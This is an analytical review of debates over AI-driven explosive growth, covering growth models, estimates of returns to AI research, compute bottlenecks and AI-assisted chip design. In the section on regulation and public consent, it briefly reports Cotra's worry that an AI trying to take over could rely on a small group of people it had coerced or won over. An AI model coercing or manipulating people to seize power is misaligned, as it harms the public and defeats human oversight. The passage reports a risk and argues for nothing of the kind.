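Old methods might become attractive again. A steel mill in 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery for each tonne of steel, and in a robot economy machinery would be scarcer than workers. Binder repeats the calculation with historical tables and finds that the American economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947, because firms kept replacing workers with equipment. With all these changes together, he estimates a maximum rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Some of the inputs are very rough. An AI model, Claude, estimated how far each type of equipment could be made cheaper and shorter-lived, and no measurements support those estimates.

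Delays also matter more when growth is this fast. Once output doubles about every six months, a six-month wait for a building largely determines how fast output can grow.

### Explosive growth without a software explosion

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu accept most of this but doubt that software will advance far ahead of everything else on its own. They worked at the research group Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Their review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output is more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count. Growth of exactly 30% a year, which doubles output about every 2.6 years, is well below Binder's maximum.

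The argument, summarised in Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, comes from standard growth theory. Twice as many workers with twice as much equipment can produce twice as much without new ideas. A larger economy also generates more ideas, so output more than doubles. Today this feedback is weak because an economy can't use its extra output to make more workers. If AI did the work, the economy could use that output to make more AI workers, and growth would keep accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this strong evidence but warn against high confidence, because the argument applies the theory far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it.

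Trammell and Korinek similarly find that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would dramatically raise growth. Automating research would bring this growth sooner but might not cause it unless production were automated too.

In a 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu said that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. Erdil gave the example of Thomas Edison, who tried many filaments before he could make a practical light bulb, and then had to build power stations because homes had no electricity. Twenty years ago, nobody had a design for today's solar panels. Manufacturers developed it while making and selling earlier ones. If technology usually advances this way, a very clever AI in a data centre would still have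 to wait for the industry around it to grow.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect labour, equipment, research and data to grow together. They compare this with China, which grew by about 10% a year while building up capital without greatly expanding its workforce. AI would let an economy expand its capital and workforce at once.

Patel asked whether a cluster of robot factories in the desert, a new Shenzhen, could take off without the rest of the world. Erdil found this much more plausible than a software-only explosion, but thought one city would probably be too small, since chipmaking alone draws on suppliers in many countries. A self-sustaining loop could still be much smaller than the world economy, but Erdil doubted that anyone would build a small one, because using AI widely would be more efficient and produce more training data.

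At the time, Erdil expected AI to be able to do every remote job by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner. By November 2026, Erdil had moved to Google DeepMind and his median date for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The two dates measure slightly different things, but his forecast has clearly moved closer. Erdil now gives a 10 to 20% chance that software alone sets off an explosion within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took the other side in the debate, puts the chance above 50%.

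Erdil also expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, a prediction people will soon be able to check. His median forecast puts full automation thirteen years after 2027.

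## The view that a few slow tasks will hold growth back for decades

Erdil and Besiroglu expect growth to take off once machines can do nearly all of the work, but other economists think the few remaining tasks would limit growth far more than that suggests. They note that average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and that electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not change that long-run rate. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. People still have to do part of the work, such as deciding which matrix to invert, even though a computer can then invert it almost instantly.

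Jones's explanation is weak links, which are necessary tasks that stay slow while everything around them speeds up. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model of economic growth based on weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

### How the slow tasks set the pace

In the model, production requires a fixed list of tasks. Farmers have always had to till the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. The tasks are complements, so unlimited tilling is no use without harvesting. Within a single task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

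A firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes later, as machines keep improving quickly while people hardly improve. But as the automated tasks become cheap, they make up a shrinking share of total costs, and improving them further adds little. Growth then depends on how fast machines take over the tasks that people still do.

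Jones and Tonetti fit the model to data on American private business from 1950 to 2023, and on five separate industries. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Most estimates of how well equipment replaces labour are between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits because the estimates also reflect firms' ability to automate more tasks. They also note that computers' share of business income has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since about 2000, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

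No statistical agency records which tasks machines have taken over. Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT list at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. They call this a "heroic measurement". By this estimate, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did each year.

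On these figures, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Machines and other capital earn about 35% of income, so their faster improvement adds 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 percentage points, to annual productivity growth (output growth beyond what extra workers and equipment account for). That is enough to explain all of the 1.2% annual growth since 1950. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, but the machines they already used had kept improving, at least 87% of that growth would not have happened.

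This result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data no longer show that automation drove growth.

### What a free task is worth

Suppose AI made all software free and unlimited. With an elasticity of 0.5, output behaves like the average speed of a journey, as in the earlier example. If a leg that takes up a share s of the travel time becomes instant, the journey takes 1 − s times as long, so the average speed becomes 1/(1 − s) times what it was. Software is about 2% of American output, so free software would make the country about 2% richer (1/0.98 ≈ 1.02).

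For any other elasticity σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti show that output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table gives the result for several shares and elasticities.

| Share of output that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

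Jones and Tonetti put all the work that people could do remotely on a computer at roughly one third of the total. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, an unlimited free supply of that work raises output by only 19%. Jones seems to have become more pessimistic since. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist's account of the published version of Jones's essay, gives the same 19% gain from an unlimited free supply of half of all inputs, which matches an elasticity of 0.2.

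The formula holds everything else fixed, so the people who used to do the now-free work stay idle. If the office workers moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the physical workforce would double, and at an elasticity of 0.3 output would rise by 48% instead of 19%. Machinery would then be the scarce input, but an economy can build more of it. The formula also leaves out any inventions that might come from unlimited free thinking.

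### How slowly an explosion could arrive

Jones and Tonetti add invention to their model as a feedback loop. A fixed share of output pays for research, research produces ideas that improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both research and production. They run a slow version, in which machines improve as quickly as they have in American business as a whole, and a fast version, in which machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

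In the slow version, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant. In the fast version, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. (The fast version starts with growth of 4.2%, twice the real figure, so its dates are an illustration and not a forecast.)

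The estimates are still changing. The Jones and Tonetti draft from January 2026 put the gain by 2060 at 19%. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk they gave that February, reports that income would take about two centuries to become infinite, even if machines eventually do everything. By May, growth reached 13% in the fast version in Jones's slides.

Weak links merely delay an explosion unless at least one of them is permanent. If machines can eventually do every task, growth still explodes, but decades later. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth speeds up for a long time and then falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the slow version, nobody could use the next 75 years of growth figures to tell which of these futures was coming.

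Jones warns that the dangers of AI may arrive sooner than the benefits. When a system is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link can do great damage, and an AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack a virology laboratory or the financial system.

### Whether the old pace still applies

The projections assume that machines will take over human tasks much as they have since 1950, or at best as they have in computing. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that a growth economist would have recognised the model's building blocks ten years ago. In the model, ideas improve every task by a common process, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever bottleneck was most expensive. The model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. It also has no digital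 workers, which firms could accumulate like machines but use like people.

The point about bottlenecks is good, but firms have always had a reason to automate expensive work, and they achieved the historical 1.7% with that incentive. Coey's argument depends on AI making firms much better at automating such work. That is plausible, but Coey doesn't model how much better they would become, and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model".

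Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early, on McCluskey's account, to show much effect from general-purpose AI. McCluskey argues that the elasticity between human and automated tasks stops mattering once people do none of the necessary tasks. Other shortages would remain, energy above all. (Even after full automation, energy output would take roughly four years to double the first time, according to Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*.)

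McCluskey also says that Jones's own model should produce fast growth under these assumptions. If so, the disagreement is mainly about when machines will be able to do ordinary physical work, and hardly about weak links. McCluskey's evidence about that timing is weaker. Much of it consists of benchmarks for cognitive tasks, with the claim that physical tasks will follow the same pattern.

Samuel Hammond doubts explosive growth for reasons that go beyond slow tasks. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), a reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, Hammond expects AI to bring an intelligence explosion and a dramatic but temporary rise in growth. He struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year for any length of time.

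As part of the argument, Hammond cites a finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years because ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu already allow for this and still get accelerating growth, since a richer economy could build ever more AI researchers. Hammond replies that the return on extra researchers would fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, but gives no measurement to support that.

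Hammond also questions whether anyone would want all the output. A pizzeria can put its profits into making more pizza only until its customers want no more. If the owners of capital spent their whole income on more capital, Hammond expects profits to collapse and leave the equivalent of China's empty "ghost cities". This is a reasonable objection to forecasts of GDP, which counts what buyers are willing to pay for. It is weaker against Binder's calculation, which counts physical output, and against an arms race, in which governments keep buying because their rivals do.

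### The last one per cent of the work

Lee argues that slow tasks will hold growth back, but does not use an economic model. Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient, or able to keep copying itself without people. Besides keeping existing machines running, the AI would have to repair its power plants, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and find substitutes for whatever ran out. It would also need robots already in place to do this work, not just the ability to control them.

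Cotra expects this within ten years and writes in Planned Obsolescence that it might come within five. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10% chance within twenty.

Lee's doubts are partly about robot bodies and partly about geography. Robots might do 99% of a job and still need somebody on the spot for the rest. If the economy needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Other people have to climb telephone poles or pull cables through crawl spaces. Lee can't say whether millions or hundreds of millions of people would be needed, but he is sure it would be more than thousands.

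This is why automating 99% of the work needn't eliminate 99% of the workers. Suppose a remote site used to need ten people, and automation leaves a tenth of one person's job. If the work can wait, one technician can travel between ten sites. But if breakdowns have to be fixed within the hour, each site needs a technician on hand for all 168 hours of the week, which takes at least five people working 40 hours each.

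Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these odd jobs at around the same time. She thinks language models followed a similar pattern, learning to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions together because developers trained them on a very broad range of text. Lee expects companies to keep choosing cheaper specialised machines that are bolted to the floor, and to have people carry parts to them and fix what breaks. If robotics advances quickly but manufacturers still make few humanoid robots, he will take that as a sign that people remain essential.

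### Whether freed workers could fill the gap

Binder's reply to arguments like these is that automation also frees people to do the remaining work. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, and Binder expects that somebody will probably have automated the last task by then. Binder adds that many jobs that seem hardest to automate, such as babysitting, have nothing to do with building factories. The same is true of most of Jones and Tonetti's own examples of work likely to stay human for decades, including teaching kindergarten and playing professional sports, though industry may well need electricians to rewire old buildings as it expands.

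The arithmetic is sound, and twentyfold is a conservative figure because it assumes that tasks can't make up for one another at all. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output would rise 72-fold if twenty times as many people worked on the last task and everything else were in unlimited supply.

But the reserve of workers wouldn't last long. An industry that doubled every year would grow twentyfold in a little over four years. To keep doubling after that with the same number of people, it would have to halve the human labour needed per unit of output every year. That is about forty times as fast as machines have taken over human tasks since 1950, on Jones and Tonetti's estimate, and about sixteen times as fast as in the computer industry. Binder's optimism about the last task therefore depends on AI being far better at automation than any earlier technology.

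The reserve is also smaller if most people can't do the remaining work. Of every hundred workers, five already do the task that machines can't. If only a fifth of the other ninety-five can learn the task and move to where it is done, nineteen more people join them. Production can then grow less than fivefold, and the shortage begins after about two years instead of four.

AI could help make up for missing skills. Forethought expects AI direction to bring most workers much closer to the level of the best ones, which makes it more plausible that a former accountant could assemble robots under instruction. But the tasks that machines can't do are unlikely to be the easiest to explain through spoken instructions, and a newcomer may need years of practice to repair high-voltage equipment or a chipmaking machine.

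Location is less of an obstacle to growth than it first appears. Factories can go where the workers are, and the technician waiting for a breakdown at a remote mine could look after a much larger mine before needing help. Lee's scattered jobs set a minimum number of people that an AI economy needs, but they don't obviously limit how much it produces. Even if that minimum were tens of millions, it would be a small fraction of the world's workers. AI could depend on people for decades, as Lee expects, while industrial output grew as fast as Binder expects.

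### Regulation and public consent

People could also decide not to let the economy grow this fast. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China's rapid growth as a precedent, but Hammond answers that China started from a much lower base. He compares this to acceleration: a person can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600. Hammond thinks explosive growth would require massive violations of property rights and different institutions.

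Binder accepts that regulation will slow things down but thinks competition would keep it from stopping them. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to another. If the United States held back, China would gain a vastly larger industrial base, and even if both agreed to stop, they would have to restrain every other country. The temptation would last as long as the ban, and Binder expects that "someone would say yes." Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian governments would have a structural advantage, and that one could lose the race to advanced AI but still win the industrial race.

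This is a strong argument against a permanent worldwide ban, but a weaker argument that growth will be fast. A permissive country gets the windfall only if it can make everything the new industry needs or buy it from countries that are holding back. Also, if every new mine, factory and power line needs a two-year permit that builders can't apply for in advance, the permits act like the two-year construction lag in Binder's own calculations. That lag cut the growth rate by more than a third. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption by more than a couple of years once AI is capable enough. But that forecast covers the AI industry, which is lightly regulated and eager to automate itself, while mines and power lines have neighbours who can object.

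Governments can also act quickly when they want to. Binder mentions that the United States put temporary export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

Workers might refuse as well. Lee thinks an AI could in principle run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doesn't think people would put up with it. Their refusal would matter as long as AI systems depended on many of them. Cotra guesses that today's systems depend on tens of millions of people. She worries that once they need only a few thousand, an AI trying to take over could get by with a small group it had coerced or won over.

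## Whether AI research can speed up without more chips

The software-first view holds only if software can improve a great deal on existing chips. If each improvement takes more computing power for experiments than the last, software can't get far ahead of chip production, and the chain depends on chip factories from the start.

### When research pays for itself

The returns to research effort, or r, is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. Forethought estimated r for software at 1.2.

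Once AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of AI software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress accelerates, but if r is below 1, progress slows.

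Chan and colleagues put this into an equation for software quality A and research effort E:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research. If E grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is greater than 1.

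Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared its growth with how fast the computing power needed for a given result had fallen. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI.

Chan and colleagues calculate from these estimates that full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They average the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

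This calculation is less certain than the value of r it uses. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them, and Ho and Whitfill warn that the data can't be used to estimate either one reliably on its own. A λ of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research, which they call unrealistic. With λ = 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

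The calculation also leaves out any shortage of compute, as Chan and colleagues say.

### When only the researchers multiply

During the years Ho and Whitfill studied, AI companies were adding both chips and researchers. An estimate of r from those years therefore measures the return on both together, but in a software explosion only the number of researchers grows.

In an appendix, Ho and Whitfill estimate how much difference this might make, using OpenAI's 2024 budget of about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. After adjustments, they put compute at roughly two-thirds of research spending. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is exactly 1, labour contributes the remaining third, so doubling the researchers without adding chips raises total research effort by just 26%, and r falls to a third of its measured value.

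| What the estimate is based on | r when compute grows too | 90% range | r when compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 | 0.4 |
| Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.42 |
| Papers on language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute, 2022–2025 | 0.96 | – | 0.32 |

Every central estimate in the last column is below 1, so on these figures a software explosion would fade. But the two-thirds cut assumes that the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is exactly 1. The cut eventually disappears if the elasticity is above 1, while the explosion fails at any value of r if it is below 1.

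The estimates could also be too low. Language models use ideas from other fields, such as a type of connection between layers that came from computer vision. They also use ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than in companies. Counting that slower-growing effort would raise r.

### The spending of four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from how much compute and labour AI companies buy. A company that wants the most research for its money will shift towards whichever input gets cheaper, and it will shift further if the two are good substitutes. In their model, when compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee rises by a percentage equal to the elasticity.

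The data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The paper reports 27 observations, although the years it lists add up to 25. Staff numbers come from the data firm PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages come partly from company accounts and partly from job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company probably used.

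In the first of their two analyses of these figures, Whitfill and Wu treat all research compute alike. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. As those models grow, each experiment takes more compute. A company's supply of experiments is then its research compute divided by the compute for a full training run, multiplied by a factor for how well it can extrapolate from smaller tests. If a test a thousandth of the size is good enough, the factor is 1,000. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

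The two versions give different results because one uses the price of a calculation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as one would expect if compute can replace people. But training runs grew faster than calculations got cheaper, so near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that staff were a poor replacement for them.

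Random error doesn't explain the gap. Even with the larger of the margins that Whitfill and Wu report, the first elasticity is probably above 1.3 and the second below 0.7. One statistical reason to prefer the second is that, if the first version were right, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed it completely.

The second version, however, has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments, before allowing for extrapolation, is therefore the same throughout their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. A later estimate put experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute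 in 2024 and final training runs at only 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. A wrong ratio wouldn't distort the result if it stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it changed.

The main problem is the sample itself, so analyzing it more carefully wouldn't solve it. Chips got cheaper, salaries rose and models grew over the same few years, in four companies that were all expanding, so it is hard to separate the effects of these trends. None of the companies faced the case that matters, in which millions of researchers suddenly become available while the stock of chips stays fixed.

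### The dispute between Davidson and Epoch AI

Ege Erdil doubts that software will take off alone, and often points to inventions that needed a great deal of trial and error. His estimate of r for computer chess, made with Besiroglu and Ho, also supports his view. It was 0.83, with a range from 0.53 to 1.12. Chess programs are rated regularly, so their progress is much better recorded than progress in most of AI.

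Epoch AI argued in 2025 that a shortage of compute would stop a software explosion early. Its main evidence was an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and equipment in American manufacturing. Epoch expected that, if AI research is similar, software efficiency would improve less than tenfold before the explosion ended.

Tom Davidson, replying in Forethought's paper on compute bottlenecks, doubts that factory data apply to AI research. He also considers what such an elasticity would imply. If it were about 0.7, an unlimited number of researchers of unlimited intelligence could make software progress only six times as fast on today's chips. Yet when eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the company's best, their median answer was also six. It would be strange if superintelligence added nothing to that speedup.

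Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible and one below thirty is doubtful. With abundant labour, a company could design each experiment better, stop unpromising ones early, run more experiments at small scale and make all its code more efficient. It could also look for improvements that need little compute, such as better tools around a finished model. Only one of these routes has to work. This is a good argument against very low ceilings, but the numbers are guesses, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

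Better software can also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If an algorithm halves the compute needed, the company can run twice as many experiments of the same quality. But Chan and colleagues point out that this doesn't help if the models used in experiments have to keep up with the leading models, because the same algorithm makes the leading models better too. The company then needs more capable models for its experiments, and can run no more of them than before.

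Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed down. This is a strong objection to treating them as perfect complements to labour, provided that past progress came from research and wasn't a by-product of bigger models.

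Davidson estimates that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, which implies that compute would matter little until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The 100,000-fold figure seems optimistic, because lowering the elasticity from 1 to 0.83 already removes about two-thirds of the gain from a thousandfold increase in labour. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year.

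Even if the elasticity is low, compute would be a rate limit and not a stop, because companies are still adding chips.

### Gains that appear only in large models

In 2025, a team led by Hans Gundlach tested how much algorithmic progress depends on scale. They retrained older types of AI model with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. The innovations they could account for made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to the summary in Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Changes that help more as models get larger contributed a factor of about 2,700, leaving only a factor of 2.6 that is the same at every scale.

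The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives only a small advantage when training compute is scarce, but the advantage grows as compute increases. Someone who measured progress only in frontier models would credit the whole advantage to better algorithms, even though most of it would not have appeared without more chips.

Older figures for image recognition show the same pattern. Epoch estimated that the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, a standard test, halved every nine months, but an OpenAI method that held capability fixed gave sixteen months. Davidson lowered an earlier estimate of r for this reason.

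These results weaken Davidson's argument about the past ten years, since algorithms may have kept improving because models kept growing. But they don't show what researchers would find if models stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models. With a fixed supply of chips, companies would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do, but nobody knows how many such algorithms there are.

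### What the 2026 models change

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement in AI would have to raise the productivity of AI research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. By their estimate, the required increase is about 15% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

The actual gain appears to be lower. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, at a time when Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That is a compound gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Anthropic's staff have since informally reported a twelvefold gain, which would be about enough if it had also taken only 16 points, but newer models have presumably gained more than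 that.

The threshold is very uncertain because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a figure of tenfold a year for all software improvements together. Using that figure and keeping everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, which Anthropic would already have passed.

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that most earlier models combine, and an intelligence explosion needs both. AI has to become able to do more research tasks, or the tasks left to people will slow research down. It also has to need less compute to run, or a fixed stock of chips can't support enough AI researchers.

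Using recent trends, Tadepalli estimates that the first return is 3.45 and the second is 1.07. Both have to exceed 1 for an explosion, and they did in 49% of simulations with randomly varied inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and the model leaves out compute for experiments. The more useful result is that the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. If the model counted only the gains that Gundlach's team found at every scale, the second return would be about 0.1 and there would be no explosion.

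Cunningham and colleagues also describe a small test of what happens when AI labour is plentiful. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the easy improvements cheaply but found almost nothing more after a few thousand dollars, while spending on human researchers kept producing results. This was a single run on one problem, but it suggests that research can stall for lack of good ideas before it runs out of chips, at least with current AI.

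Ord's work on time lags bears on the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate. By the third doubling, software quality would be doubling in less time than a leading training run takes, which is about three months. At ten times today's pace, each three-month generation would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as the one before. Companies could avoid needing such large jumps by improving finished models or shortening their training runs. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought expects better algorithms to make shorter runs possible, but nobody has shown how short they could get.

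### Which data would decide it

AI companies hold most of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how each has changed over time. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026, but it hasn't said what the share is. The share matters because AI systems that do research need the same chips as their experiments.

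Spending records alone would not be enough to choose between the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's analysis. Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment in which a company randomly assigns research teams different compute budgets and compares what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour, perhaps using AI agents because they are cheaper than people. A shortage of chips needn't hold software back if teams with twice the labour and the same compute do nearly as well as teams with twice as much of both, but it will if they do hardly better than teams with the original amounts. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make in each case.

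The other test is whether small experiments predict what works in large models. Companies could test each improvement they have adopted on models of several sizes and record the smallest size at which it clearly helped. If that size has stayed the same while leading models have grown, AI researchers could do much of their work on existing chips. If it has grown in step with leading models, researchers will need more chips for each new generation.

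## Whether AI can speed up the design and making of chips

If software can't improve much on existing chips, a takeoff has to wait for new ones. People and computers first have to design those chips, which is work AI could take over, and then factories have to make them.

### From idea to data centre

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides a chip's development into thirteen stages. EDA, or electronic design automation, is the software engineers use to design chips. Planners decide what the chip is for and how much power and space it may use. Architects split it into blocks and work out how data will move between them. Engineers then write code that describes what each part does on every tick of the chip's clock. Only 20 to 30% of that code is usually new, because companies license or reuse the rest.

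Engineers then verify the code by running it on millions of random inputs and trying to prove mathematically that its most important parts work. Software turns the finished code into a network of logic gates, and physical designers then arrange the gates on the chip and wire them together. When the layout passes its last checks, the company sends it to the fab, a milestone called tape-out.

All the work on a chip before tape-out, when the design is sent for manufacturing, is intellectual. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, which explains the venture firm's investment in a chip-design startup, gives 18 to 36 months for this work on chips that use the newest manufacturing processes. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* gives two to three years. Verification can account for 70% of the effort.

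After tape-out, the work is mostly physical. Technicians make the masks, which carry the pattern for each layer of the chip, and the wafers go through thousands of processing steps. For an AI chip, another factory then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory in a single package. Engineers test the chips, partly by running them hot for 72 to 168 hours to find those that would fail early. The first version rarely goes into production, and correcting it often requires new masks. A full set costs tens of millions of dollars.

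OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, developed with the chip company Broadcom, is a recent example with real dates. The dates come from OpenAI and from *OpenAI Jalapeño* by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who tested the chip in OpenAI's laboratory.

| Stage | Kind of work | Typical time | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, code, verification and layout | Thinking | 18–36 months | 9 months, to November 2025 |
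| Masks, wafers and packaging | Physical | 3–4 months for the wafers, plus packaging | about 6 months, to May 2026 |
| Testing in the laboratory | Both | months | 3 months by August 2026, and continuing |
| Corrected version | Both | months for each one | in the fab in August 2026 |
| First use in data centres | Physical | – | planned for the end of 2026 |
| Most of the output | Physical | – | planned for the end of 2027 |

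First samples can come back sooner than the table suggests. Wong and colleagues give 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out, and a customer can cut several more weeks by paying for priority.

### AlphaChip and the argument about it

The best-known use of AI in chip design covers one step of the layout, arranging large blocks such as memory arrays on the chip. A bad arrangement makes the wires longer and the chip slower. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system, later named AlphaChip, could arrange the blocks at least as well as people could, in under six hours instead of the weeks or months people had needed. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the method to learning a board game. AlphaChip starts with an empty grid, places one component at a time, and gets a score for the finished layout.

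Other chip researchers could not reproduce the result. A team at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the method, since Google had not released all of its code and data, and found in 2023 that human experts and an older technique called simulated annealing did better. (Annealing makes random changes to a layout and becomes less and less willing to accept bad ones.)

*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) objected that the replication had tested a crippled version of AlphaChip. AlphaChip is supposed to be trained on other chips first, and the replication skipped this step. On one public processor design, AlphaChip took 48 hours without this training to approach the result it produced in six hours with it. The replication also used 26 processes to gather experience instead of 512, stopped training too early, and tested on older kinds of chip. *Nature* investigated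 the original paper and upheld it in 2024.

The critics, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), then reran the tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a paper they have revised since Google's reply. They started from the pre-trained model Google had released, added modern test chips, used 256 processes and trained for twice as many rounds as Google suggested. Annealing and human experts still did better, and used far less computing power.

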